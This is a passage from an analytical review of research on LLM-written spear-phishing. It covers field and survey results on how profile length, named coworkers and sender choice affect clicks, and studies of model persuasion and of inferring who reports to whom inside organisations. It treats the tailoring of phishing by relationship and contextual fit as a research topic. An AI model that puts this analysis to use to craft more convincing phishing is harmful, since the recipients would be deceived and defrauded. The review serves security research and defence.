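If information about the target makes an email more convincing, people with more of it online should be easier to deceive. To test this, Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups of about equal size by the length of their profile, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). They also sent generic emails to some people in each group.

| Profile | LLM spear-phishing: clicks of emails delivered | Both generic emails: clicks of emails delivered | Difference in percentage points |
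|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to 476 tokens) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 7.2 |
| Medium (477 to 656 tokens) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 5.4 |
| Long (over 656 tokens) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 0.9 |

People with the longest profiles were about half as likely as the others to click on a personalized email. Personalization made no detectable difference for them, although the confidence interval runs from about 3 percentage points worse than a generic email to 4.5 points better.

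This is the opposite of what one might expect, especially on the relationship view, because a longer profile should give an LLM more material for working out who somebody works with. But profile length is a crude measure of what is known about a person. An LLM wrote the profiles, and a long one might contain many useful facts or just padding. The system also read at most five web pages per person, so it could have missed most of what was online about a well-known professor.

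The bigger problem is that the researchers did not control how much information was available about each target. People with long profiles differ from people with short ones in many ways, such as seniority, so the drop in clicks could be due to how the LLM used long profiles or to these other differences.

### Whether the details got lost

Czybik and colleagues favour the first explanation. On their account, an LLM given only a few facts repeats them directly in a short email closely tied to the person, but when given many facts, it paraphrases them, drops some and drifts off the subject, which makes the email less personal.

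They support this with three measures. The first is the cosine similarity between the text collected from the web and the profile. If **a** and **b** are lists of how often each token occurs in the two texts, the similarity is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 if both texts use the same tokens in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

The second measure is the share of the profile's tokens that also appear in the email. The third is the Jaccard similarity between the 15 most frequent tokens in the profile and the 15 most frequent in the email, leaving out common words like "the". It is the number of tokens that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two shared tokens give 2/28, or about 0.07, and three give 3/27, or about 0.11, so a score of 0.1 or less means that the lists share at most two.

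| Measure | Short profiles | Medium profiles | Long profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of web text and profile (60th percentile) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of profile tokens in the email (median) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Emails with a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 or less | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Click rate (of emails delivered) | 12.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% |

All three measures are worst for long profiles, which fits the explanation, but they match the click rates only loosely. The similarity between web text and profile falls more from short to medium profiles than from medium to long ones, whereas the click rate barely changes in the first step and halves in the second. The other two measures hardly vary, and a fall from 0.18 to 0.17 seems too small to explain the loss of half the clicks.

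Emails based on longer profiles may have contained more tokens from the profile, even if a slightly smaller share of the profile reached the email. For example, 18% of a 400-token profile is 72 tokens, while 17% of an 800-token profile is 136.

Counting tokens also can't show whether the LLM kept the facts that matter. An email with "your work on rivers" in place of "hydrology" would score badly even though it might convince a hydrologist, while one that repeated the university's name five times would score well. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to read the emails and count the correct, specific details.

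Other research supports the broader idea that LLMs often gain little from extra information about a person. The Instagram-based emails of Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, for instance, each used only one or two real details. In a test of personalized question answering in *PersonaFactor* (2026), a small LLM improved quickly with the first few items from a user's history and then levelled off. In *APeB* (2026), LLMs including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to work out which product a particular shopper had bought. A history from the right shopper helped more than a shuffled one, but adding more of it brought limited benefit. This suggests the problem isn't confined to the small models in the phishing experiment.

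Information can also make results worse if the LLM selects it badly. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, had LLMs predict whether a Reddit comment would change a particular user's mind. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.25 with no information about the user and only 0.08 to 0.11 with profiles made by existing methods. With profiles tailored to the topic under discussion, it scored 0.28.

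However, GPT-4o mini ranked the comments almost as well with the existing profiles as without any, so the profiles may mainly have made it more reluctant to predict that anyone would change their mind. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did better with most of the existing profiles than with none. In the findings on question answering and shopping, gains levelled off rather than falling by half. This makes it plausible that long profiles added little, but it doesn't explain why emails based on them did so much worse than emails based on short ones.

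### People who get invitations every week

The rival explanation is that people with a lot of public information about them behave differently. Czybik and colleagues mention that such people may know more about phishing or handle email differently. They may also be senior people who get so many messages that they ignore most from strangers.

People with long profiles clicked on 5.5% of the generic emails, the same rate as people with short profiles. This is moderate evidence against the idea that prominent people are more careful about everything, since they would then have clicked less on the generic emails too. The benefit of personalization fell from 7.2 percentage points for short profiles to 0.9 for long ones, and a fall that large would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the true benefit were the same for both groups. But each generic click rate is based on just ten clicks,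 and the ratio of personalized to generic click rates fell from 2.3 to 1.2, which is not statistically significant.

Prominent academics might be more careful about invitations in particular, because they get a lot of unwanted email from dubious journals and conferences, much of it already personalized. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices*, an article in German, describes companies that collect names and paper titles from the medical database PubMed and send invitations citing the recipient's own work. Many researchers only learn to recognize these with experience. The LLM's spear-phishing emails were mostly invitations and offers of collaboration, so a well-known professor may have taken them for more of this spam. A password email or a staff survey wouldn't raise the same suspicion, which would explain why the generic emails did no worse with this group.

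Some evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Decoding Correlations in Predatory Business Practices and Physicians’ Strategies*, Martinino, Smeenk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 978 physicians and medical students about emails from dubious journals and conferences. Those who got more than ten conference emails a week had a median of 14 publications, compared with 3 for those who got none. Of respondents with a PhD, 46% said they deleted emails from dubious journals and conferences straight away, compared with 27% of those without one.

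But 74% of those with a PhD said that they sometimes replied to ask for more information, while 59% of the others said they did so sometimes or always. This doesn't necessarily mean that people with a PhD are easier to deceive, because people who get more of these emails have more chances to reply to one. The survey also relied on self-reports, and only about a fifth of those invited completed it. It makes the explanation plausible for academics in general, but can't show that the explanation applied at this university, especially as Czybik and colleagues had no demographic information about their participants.

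More information did help in two experiments that varied the information instead of the person. In the SpearSim role-play by Xu and colleagues, better-informed attackers were more successful. Francia and colleagues found that people rated emails as more convincing when the LLM had more workplace detail. Neither study measured real clicks, but they suggest that extra information doesn't in itself make emails worse, and that the fall in clicks at the university had more to do with the recipients, the kind of email they got, or the LLMs' poor use of long profiles.

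### Seven minutes per person

The human expert's emails got 24 clicks from 99 delivered (24%), 2.3 times the 10.4% rate of the LLM's spear-phishing emails. With so few recipients, the expert's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the LLM's rate.

This comparison is better controlled than most in the field. The researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from everyone with public information. The expert, a senior researcher in phishing and security, spent five minutes per person gathering public information from five websites and two minutes writing the email. The expert had to use the same invented senders as the LLM, so the topics were similar.

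The LLM's emails seem to have been limited by how well it used the information rather than by how much there was. An expert can skim five pages and notice the one fact that gives a stranger a good reason to write. If Ines had given a talk about late payments to suppliers, an expert might build the whole email around it, while a weaker writer would list her job title, her department and three of her interests.

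The expert may also have started with better material. The expert and the LLMs had access to the same public sources, but the expert could read the pages directly, while the LLM that wrote the emails saw only a profile compiled by other small LLMs. After reviewing the emails, Czybik and colleagues identified the quality of the profiles as the main limitation. In a small trial with people who had agreed to take part, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. So a better profile might remove some of the expert's advantage, even if the same model writes the emails.

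The kind of skill the expert had is harder to identify, because Czybik and colleagues don't report how the two sets of emails differed in content. The expert may have picked better topics, which would support the fit view, or written more natural prose, which would support the generic one. The expert could also have worked out from a staff page who the recipient worked with, and used that. In the follow-up survey, all four people who rated the expert's emails gave them 5 out of 5 for personal connection, while the LLM's emails averaged 4.11. Four people are far too few to rely on, and "personal connection" could mean many different things.

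The study also used only one expert, so the result may reflect that person's talent more than people's ability in general. The expert's emails might also have helped to show whether the LLM or the recipients caused the drop for long profiles. If the expert had also done badly with prominent people, the cause would more likely be the recipients. But Czybik and colleagues set the expert's 100 recipients aside before dividing the rest by profile length, and about 33 people per group would have been too few anyway.

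There is no good reason to treat the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. The expert had seven minutes per target, which is too little to reach the limit of what is possible, and an LLM can spend as long on each person as the attacker will pay for. The models in the experiment were small even for their time, and current ones are much more capable. The expert's advantage shows that public information could support much better emails than these LLMs wrote, but it doesn't show how much better.

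### Twelve invented senders

In the experiment, the LLM chose each sender from a list of 12 invented people at outside organizations, such as a conference or a training programme. However much information it had about a target, it could not write in the name of the target's manager, colleague or friend. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of email described at the start of BIFOLD's press release, which seems to come from a colleague and mentions a current project.

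That rules out the mechanism through which relationships had their largest effect in earlier experiments. For Ines, who works in payments, the LLM could have picked the organizer of a finance seminar as the sender, but it could not have picked Tomasz. The choice of sender depended on contextual fit, meaning how well an outsider's role suited the recipient.

The LLM could still have mentioned a real colleague, but the system wasn't designed to look for one. Its profiles were meant to cover details such as the person's name, interests and institutions. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues describe this as personalization with static details such as job title and employer. An earlier step was supposed to remove web content that didn't concern the individual, and Czybik and colleagues give unrelated staff listings as an example. Staff listings are one of the main ways an outsider could learn that Ines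 and Tomasz work in the same team, so the system may have discarded much of the evidence about relationships before any model began to write.

Some emails probably did draw on the target's relationships, for instance where a page named a co-author. Czybik and colleagues don't report how many emails named another person, whether that person knew the recipient, or whether those emails got more clicks. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain of 4.5 clicks per 100 emails came from relationships, interests or job. We also can't tell from the success of the short profiles or the failure of the long ones whether a better model of the target's relationships would have helped.

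## Whether naming a colleague adds to knowing the job

Suppose an attacker knows that Ines pays suppliers at the water company, and then learns that she and Tomasz are moving the supplier records to a new system. On the relationship view, mentioning Tomasz should make the email noticeably more convincing. On the fit view, most of the effect should come from matching the email to her job, for example by writing about supplier invoices. On the generic view, neither her job nor Tomasz's name should add much.

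The 2026 survey by Francia and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. They varied the information the LLM received and showed every participant emails from every level. Their results therefore can't be explained by differences between kinds of people, which make the German university's results hard to interpret.

The 180 participants gave their name, employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker, and a short description of a project they shared with that person. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels. Participants saw the emails in random order, rated how convincing each was from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it. GPT-4o failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

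| Level | Information given to GPT-4o | Ratings | Average convincingness | Click intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 360 | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1 plus name and job title | 360 | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2 plus job duties | 358 | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3 plus coworker and shared project | 358 | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Level 1 emails reached about three quarters of level 4's click intention. This gives the generic view some support, because a fluent email with a plausible story and the employer's name was enough to produce most of that intention. But every email named the employer, so the survey did not test how an email with no information about the recipient would do.

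### From the job to the colleague

Francia and colleagues report that the odds of choosing to open the link were 2.29 times as high at level 4 as at level 1 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.43). At that ratio, someone with a 30% chance of choosing the link at level 1 would have about a 50% chance at level 4.

The rise in the table, from 31.9% to 43.0%, gives an odds ratio of only 1.6. The published figure is higher because it comes from a model that accounts for how willing each participant was to click in general. People who would open nearly everything or nearly nothing hardly respond to the level of detail, which shrinks the difference in the overall percentages.

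Knowing about a colleague could make a difference between level 3 and level 4, because level 3 already includes everything about the job. Level 1 is the wrong comparison for the dispute about relationships, since level 4 differs from it by the recipient's name, title and duties as well as the coworker and project.

Francia and colleagues did not publish a test of the step from level 3 to level 4, but their estimates allow a rough one. Convincingness rose by about 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 0 to 7, which is on the edge of statistical significance. The odds of choosing the link rose by a factor of about 1.65 (2.29 for level 4 against level 1, divided by 1.39 for level 3 against level 1), with an interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.5. Both intervals assume that this comparison is about as precise as the published ones. The extra information at level 4 probably helped, but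 modestly.

Adding the job duties at level 3, by contrast, did not change click intention. This is weak evidence against the fit view, because a job title already reveals a lot about someone's daily work. If the prompt identifies Ines as a payments clerk, GPT-4o can infer that she probably handles invoices.

More detail didn't help with everyone, either. Francia and colleagues report one participant's ratings of four emails, one from each level. From level 1 to level 4, the ratings were 100, 90, 50 and 70.

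There is no sign that a coworker's name encourages checking, even though it gives the reader someone to ask. Among participants who would not open the link, about half chose to investigate at every level (49% to 52%). The share who would report the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%.

### A coworker and a project together

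The rise at level 4 could be due to the coworker, the project or both, because GPT-4o received them together. In Ines's case, Tomasz's name is information about a relationship, but the new records system is mostly contextual fit, since an email about it would suit anyone working on the system. An email from a stranger about the system might have worked just as well without mentioning Tomasz.

Participants also gave little information about the coworker, only a first name and a project. The survey had no field for whether the coworker was their manager, their assistant or someone in another department, so GPT-4o could only guess what the coworker might ask the participant to do. Level 4 therefore tested the effect of adding a contact and a shared project, which is much less than a good attacker should know under the relationship view.

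GPT-4o was also free to choose a different sender, tone, request and set of persuasion cues for each email. A shared project makes it easy to write a harmless request, such as asking for comments on a plan, while an LLM that knows only the employer's name may write about staff benefits or account security instead. If the level 4 requests seemed more ordinary, they could have raised click intention even among participants who ignored the coworker's name. Francia and colleagues did not assign persuasion cues to particular levels, but some cues may still have been more common at some levels than at others.

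### Who cited the coworker

After collecting the data, two of the researchers sorted the emails by apparent sender and by whether a named sender mentioned the participant's coworker.

| Apparent sender | Emails | Average convincingness | Click intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department or other entity | 258 | 55.2 | 31.0% |
| Named person who doesn't cite the coworker | 878 | 59.9 | 35.1% |
| Named person who cites the coworker | 300 | 65.7 | 47.3% |

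Emails from a stranger who mentioned a real colleague did much better than emails from a department. But all 300 of the stranger's emails were at level 4, so they also benefited from the project and all the other information GPT-4o had. Francia and colleagues therefore treat these figures as descriptive only.

KSL's news story about the Brigham Young University team's work, *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, cites the university for the claim that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to be clicked on than those from a generic organization. The figure seems to come from misreading the odds ratio of 2.29, which compares level 4 with level 1. The percentages for the two kinds of sender differ by a factor of about 1.5, and they measure intentions to click, not actual clicks.

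None of the 1,436 emails posed as the coworker. Francia and colleagues suggest that this may be because of GPT-4o's safeguards, or because its instructions never named the coworker as the sender. The survey therefore doesn't measure the effect of an email seeming to come from someone the reader knows, which made a large difference in the Indiana experiment.

The 58 level-4 emails outside this group of 300 seem at first to offer a better comparison, because GPT-4o had the same kinds of information when it wrote them. The published percentages imply that participants would have opened the link in 154 of all 358 level-4 emails, and in 142 of the 300 in which a named person cited the coworker. That leaves 12 of the 58, or about 21%. The average convincingness of these 58 also works out to about 57, roughly the same as at level 1.

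The gap between 47% and 21% is far larger than any in the first table, but it is not strong evidence for the relationship view, because some of the 58 emails may well have mentioned the coworker. GPT-4o's instructions called for the coworker's name in every level-4 email. The researchers counted any email from a department as a department email, whether or not it cited the coworker, and they say that emails from organizations sometimes did. The gap may therefore reflect a preference for emails from people over emails from departments.

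The coworker's name could even have made the department emails less effective. If all 58 came from departments, then department emails got a click intention of 34% at the three lower levels (68 of 200) and 21% at level 4. A true detail can look odd coming from the wrong sender, and Ines might wonder why the benefits office knows what she and Tomasz are working on. But with only 12 positive answers among the 58, the difference could be due to chance, and Francia and colleagues don't say in the text how many of the 58 came from departments.

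Emails that seem to come from acquaintances may also have a generic advantage. Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* (2026) reports that impersonation emails drew especially low suspicion from the 70 people who rated the Instagram-based emails in Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues' study. Several of the phishing emails seemed to come from trusted contacts or to continue an earlier conversation, but the raters didn't know these contacts. If an email can seem safer just because it sounds like a message between acquaintances, some of the 47.3% may come from the casual mention of a first name, and a made-up colleague might have produced part of the same effect.

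### Reasons for and against

Each participant also explained what made their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails convincing and what made them less so. Francia and colleagues sorted 701 usable answers by theme and counted how many mentions of each theme were favourable or unfavourable to the email. The table leaves out 22 mentions that gave no specific reason.

| Theme | For the email | Against the email | Share in favour |
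|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, favour or reward | 72 | 23 | 76% |
| Personal details and relevance | 220 | 109 | 67% |
| Urgency or pressure | 43 | 39 | 52% |
| Tone and style | 152 | 174 | 47% |
| Sender | 61 | 84 | 42% |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 | 24% |
| Channel | 4 | 58 | 6% |

Personal details counted in an email's favour about twice as often as against it. When they counted against it, it was usually because they were wrong or vague. One email, for example, mentioned an events coordination team that the participant's employer didn't have. This is good evidence against the idea that almost any plausible detail will do, at least when people read carefully.

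It is much weaker evidence about relationships, because the theme covers names, job titles, employers, duties, projects and coworkers, and Francia and colleagues don't count mentions of coworkers separately. The favourable comments they quote under it are about employers, job roles, projects and routine tasks such as scheduling, not about people. A few selected quotations can't settle which view is right, but these seem closer to the fit view than to the relationship view.

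The results on urgency count against the generic view, since urgency put off nearly as many people as it persuaded. This suggests that pressure isn't reliable, though it might still have an effect by winning some readers and losing others. Rewards did much better, and several participants were also impressed by an official-sounding sender, such as a security team. An LLM can use both of these cues without knowing anything about the reader. However, only 14% of the answers mentioned a reward, while 46% mentioned personal details.

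Participants almost always saw the wrong channel as a warning sign. They said they would expect a document to arrive in Microsoft Teams, or a serious problem to prompt a phone call. Under the definitions used here, using the wrong channel is a failure of contextual fit, and Francia and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be unable to infer which channel is normal in a particular workplace. But the channel can also depend on the relationship. If Tomasz always walks to Ines's desk when he needs a payment approved, an email from him would seem strange to her but normal to a clerk in another office. An attacker could not learn this from her job title or his first name.

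Participants distrusted the requested actions for similar reasons. Many treated any request for a password or a sensitive document as a sign of phishing, however professional the email looked. Others objected that the request wasn't part of their job or the way their employer did things. These reactions are another reason why GPT-4o's freedom to change the request from one level to the next is a serious problem for comparing the levels.

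### The boss who introduced himself

A few comments from the 2024 text-message study by Francia and colleagues are more clearly about relationships. One participant, whose boss was called James, saw a message whose sender introduced himself as James, found it strange and said "that doesn't sound like my boss". The name was probably a coincidence, because nobody had given the message writers the names of participants' colleagues. Another was immediately suspicious of a message about a library decision, because such decisions would normally go through them.

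As the relationship view predicts, these participants compared the message with how a particular person behaves or with who is responsible for what. A writer would have needed to know more than the right name to deceive the first participant, and more than the fact of a library job to deceive the second.

Readers can also supply a relationship themselves. The participant whose boss was called James thought that another message, about plants, might have come from someone in their church congregation. No one had told GPT-4 or the students about a congregation. When readers do this, a vague message may sometimes work better than one that names the wrong person.

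These comments all come from a study of 25 people, so they show that such reactions occur but not how common they are.

### True details in a survey

Participants in the 2026 survey knew they were judging simulated phishing, saw no genuine emails alongside it and couldn't choose to ignore an email, so the overall click intention of 36.9% is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Because these conditions were the same at all four levels, the comparison between levels is more trustworthy than the percentages.

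Even that comparison could be distorted, because participants had typed in the coworker's name and the project shortly before they read the emails. Seeing those details again might have made an email feel more relevant, or reminded people where the information came from. Either effect would probably be strongest at level 4, which used the most distinctive details.

People also may not behave as they say they would. Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues (2014), in *Using phishing experiments and scenario-based surveys to understand security behaviours in practice*, found no correlation between the results of a scenario-based survey and those of a phishing experiment. In the experiment, more information about the target made employees more likely to fall for the attack. This makes the general direction of Francia and colleagues' results more believable, but it doesn't show whether a coworker's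 name was the useful part of the information.

People give real inboxes less attention than they give a survey. *New Research Shows Why Employees Click On Phishing Emails*, from Beauceron Security, a company that runs phishing simulations, describes a survey of 6,293 employees who had just failed a simulation. Employees attributed half of the clicks to emails that looked legitimate or resembled something they were expecting, which favours the fit view. They attributed nearly 40% to rushing through their email on "autopilot". Someone in a rush might not notice that an email names a coworker, or that it names the wrong one. A true relationship could therefore matter less in practice than in a survey that asks people to judge each email and explain their judgement. However, these reasons are self-reported, and people who have just failed a test may prefer to say that they were busy.

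Finally, participants supplied every detail GPT-4o received about them. The survey therefore measures how readers respond to accurate information, and it can't show whether an LLM would have found the coworker or the project by itself. When Maroni tested a system of LLM agents offline, in 85.5% of cases the system chose topics relevant to the online profiles it had found, but the topics were relevant to the actual target in only 50.5%, largely because the system had often identified the wrong person. An attacker whose system makes such mistakes would send many emails that name the wrong colleague or project, and wrong details were one of the main reasons survey participants gave for not believing an email.

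## Whether the model works out relationships or repeats what it is given

Researchers have to test an LLM directly to find out whether it can work out for itself who deals with whom.

Three abilities are easy to confuse here:

1. **Repeating a tie.** The profile states that Ines reports to Tomasz, and the LLM names him as her manager.
2. **Inferring a tie.** No page states the connection, and the LLM works it out from a conference programme and an old press release.
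3. **Predicting from a tie.** The LLM judges how Ines would receive a particular request from Tomasz. She might send him a list of unpaid invoices without a second thought, but ring him before changing a supplier's bank details.

An LLM could be bad at inferring relationships and still predict well from those it is told about. Full relationship modelling requires both inference and prediction. Most phishing experiments so far have only required the model to repeat relationships it was given, and some have not required even that. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, for example, the university's own system filled in the supervisors' names.

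### Choosing which facts to reveal

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of whether an LLM plans around what another person thinks. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, they had OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model trained to reason at length before it answers, play a persuasion game.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target also has its own values, and might like or dislike fast development.

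Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target starts out preferring C and likes both safety and fast development. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Revealing everything loses the game, because the target then learns that B suits it even better. The persuader therefore has to choose facts that fit what the target knows and wants. The persuader can see this information in one condition and has to ask or guess in the other.

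Luck rarely wins. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in square brackets is the chance of then hitting both necessary ones. The probability peaks at 7.5%, when *n* is 6.

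Moore and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its mind only if new facts made another proposal better by its own values. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them, and in the third, people used their own values. The table gives the share of games the persuader won.

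| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 65% (about 200 games) | 6% (about 200) |
| Bot | People | 22% (199) | 29% (202) |
| People, assigned values | o3 | 66% (35) | 51% (43) |
| People, assigned values | People | 35% (62) | 34% (44) |
| People, own values | o3 | 94% (18) | 43% (23) |
| People, own values | People | 54% (48) | 37% (57) |

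Against the bot, o3 was about three times as successful as people when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. People did moderately well either way. Against human targets, o3 had a higher success rate than people in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see what the target knew and wanted.

The experiments with human targets were much smaller than they look, because Moore and colleagues dropped every game in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, didn't match the target's values. In the third experiment, this removed three quarters of o3's completed games, so its 94% win rate is 17 wins out of 18. o3's lead in that condition was still significant when the researchers put the dropped games back in, so the direction of the result is believable, but not its exact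 size.

When human targets had assigned values that o3 couldn't see, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game, and still won half the games. Moore and colleagues worked out that the bot would have gone along with o3 after just 2% of the same conversations. So o3 mostly won by some means that wouldn't have worked on the bot, such as rhetoric or sheer volume of argument.

Part of this gap comes from how the targets handled ties. When two proposals were equally good, the bot always kept its earlier favourite, while a person could switch to the persuader's choice without being worse off. People also rarely chose a worse proposal than the bot would have. The human targets may therefore have been accommodating as much as gullible.

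### Failing to ask

Moore and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links cues to behaviour, as in "clerks usually do what their managers ask". Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour. An attacker using it could work out that Ines will pay an invoice because she believes Tomasz has approved it, and so won't pay if he told her this morning that he hadn't. On their account, people can use the causal kind to plan what to say, while o3 relies on associations, which are enough when someone gives it the target's knowledge and values but not when it has to discover them.

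How people and o3 played against the bot fits this account. When they couldn't see the bot's knowledge and values, people asked 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. People seem to have found out what they needed to know and then acted on it, whereas o3 relied more on revealing facts.

But the scores can't establish how o3 reasons. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may instead have had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it had learned, or may have been confused by a partner that volunteered no information.

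Their earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), suggests a narrower explanation. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games against the same kind of bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but did not do significantly better than chance when it couldn't. The researchers then varied the condition where this information was hidden. A hint that asking questions might help made little difference. An example of a successful game raised o1-preview's success rate to 60%. When the model had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of its games, about as often as when it could see the bot's knowledge and values.

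Each variant had only 20 games, so the true figure for the last one could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even so, the result suggests that o1-preview could use information about a target but mainly failed to seek it out. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is itself part of understanding other people. That is a fair point about theory of mind, but it matters less for an attacker, who can build a system that always looks up the information first.

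### From the game to an email

The game differs from phishing in ways that could make it understate or overstate how well a model would do at phishing. It concerns beliefs and values and includes no reporting relationships. It is also a conversation, whereas an attacker's system gathers information beforehand by searching the web. o3's tendency not to ask questions is therefore weak evidence about whether such a system would discover that Ines reports to Tomasz.

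The condition in which o3 could see everything is closer to phishing, because it resembles writing from a profile, and o3 did very well in it. This suggests that an LLM can do more with accurate information about a person than copy it into a message. However, the loss of detail in the German university's emails shows that a system can also fail to use the information it has.

Persuading someone doesn't require a good model of them, and this is the finding that carries over best. o3 won half its games against people it knew almost nothing about. Similarly, untailored political messages persuaded readers the models knew nothing about.

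Newer models do better on some related tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave six models goals such as making one character believe that another is in the lobby when she isn't. The models had to do this by moving people and objects between rooms to control what each character saw. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. It completed 350 of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, compared with 209 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

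GPT-5 is clearly good at this kind of planning around other people's beliefs. But the characters went wherever the model sent them, and their beliefs followed directly from what they had seen. GPT-5 never had to find out what anyone wanted, which o3 had failed to do. The result shows progress in predicting how people's beliefs will change, but not in discovering facts about the people themselves.

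Earlier models often failed when researchers made small changes to a familiar problem. In a classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so has a false belief about what is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman altered such stories in 2023 so that the person no longer had a false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original versions but often answered the altered ones as if the person still had a false belief, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

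This weakness has shrunk. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new alterations based on Ullman's principles, so that models couldn't have seen them in training, and found that reasoning models handled changes more consistently. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. The added reliability is useful to an attacker whether or not the reasoning is new.

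### Ties that no document states

None of these tests involves an organization. *ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence on inferring workplace ties. It uses 907 questions about 2,341 anonymized documents from a real company. Some answers appear in a single document, and others require combining facts from several. For the remaining 234 questions, no document states the relation being asked about. One report might state that an engineer worked on a module, while other documents place that module within a project. A colleague would know that the engineer worked on the project, even though no document states it.

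Zheng and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Where the answer is | Model received the right documents | Model searched step by step | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 87.4% | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Stated across several | 93.8% | 35.6% | 52.5% |
| Not stated anywhere | 69.6% | 13.5% | 36.2% |

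When given the right documents, the models recovered about 70% of the unstated relations. Without any documents, they got only 7.9% right, so they weren't relying on general knowledge alone. This is good evidence that current LLMs can infer organizational ties and not only repeat stated ones.

The models are probably somewhat better at working out unstated relationships than 70% suggests. The instructions told them not to assert anything absent from the documents, which may have discouraged them from inferring answers that were deliberately left out. In about a fifth of the answers that scored zero, the model answered that the fact wasn't in the documents. However, the three kinds of question differ in more than whether the answer is stated. In a small check using questions about the same people and projects, accuracy fell from 80% to 65% when the relationship was unstated, a smaller drop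 than the one in the table.

The models had more trouble finding the evidence than drawing conclusions from it. When they had to search step by step, their accuracy on unstated relationships fell to 13.5%. The search would be harder still for an outsider's system, which would have access only to public pages.

The questions in *ENTLORE* cover projects, modules and departments, but not who manages whom. For phishing, the direction of a tie matters as much as its existence, since a manager can tell an employee to pay an invoice but not the other way round. Some evidence suggests that models are worse at identifying a tie's direction than its existence.

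In *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), native speakers and six models labelled the relationships in 100 scenes from French and Egyptian films. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels on the type of relationship almost as well as two people agreed with each other (0.74 against 0.78 in French, 0.83 against 0.85 in Arabic). It did much worse at judging which character had more power (0.32 against 0.57 in French, 0.23 against 0.44 in Arabic).

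People also disagreed a lot about power, so the question itself is part of the difficulty. Power in a film scene can depend on charm or threats, whereas in an office a job title often determines who can approve a payment. The models tended to mistake coercion and rewards for legitimate authority. This leads to errors about families and films, but it might not make guesses about a payments department much less accurate.

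Conversation alone gives models less information about a relationship. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini read transcripts of 607 real conversations and judge whether the speakers already knew each other. It was right 67.7% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 72.7%. The model did beat that rule on a measure that weights strangers and acquaintances equally. It recognized two of 15 pairs of coworkers. The researchers also tried several methods in which copies of the model debated or competed, and the best of these recognized four. The larger GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 mini.

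Fifteen pairs are too few to conclude much, and people also found the task hard. Still, comparing the result with *ENTLORE* suggests that LLMs can infer ties from records of who worked on what, but are much less able to infer them from the way people talk. This would help attackers, because staff pages and conference programmes are more like work records than conversations.

### Tests on an invented company

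A more direct test would use a fictional company, because researchers could decide every fact about it and no model could have read about it in training. The model would answer questions about ordinary requests, such as who could approve an employee's holiday or ask them to pay an invoice early, so the test wouldn't require generating any phishing.

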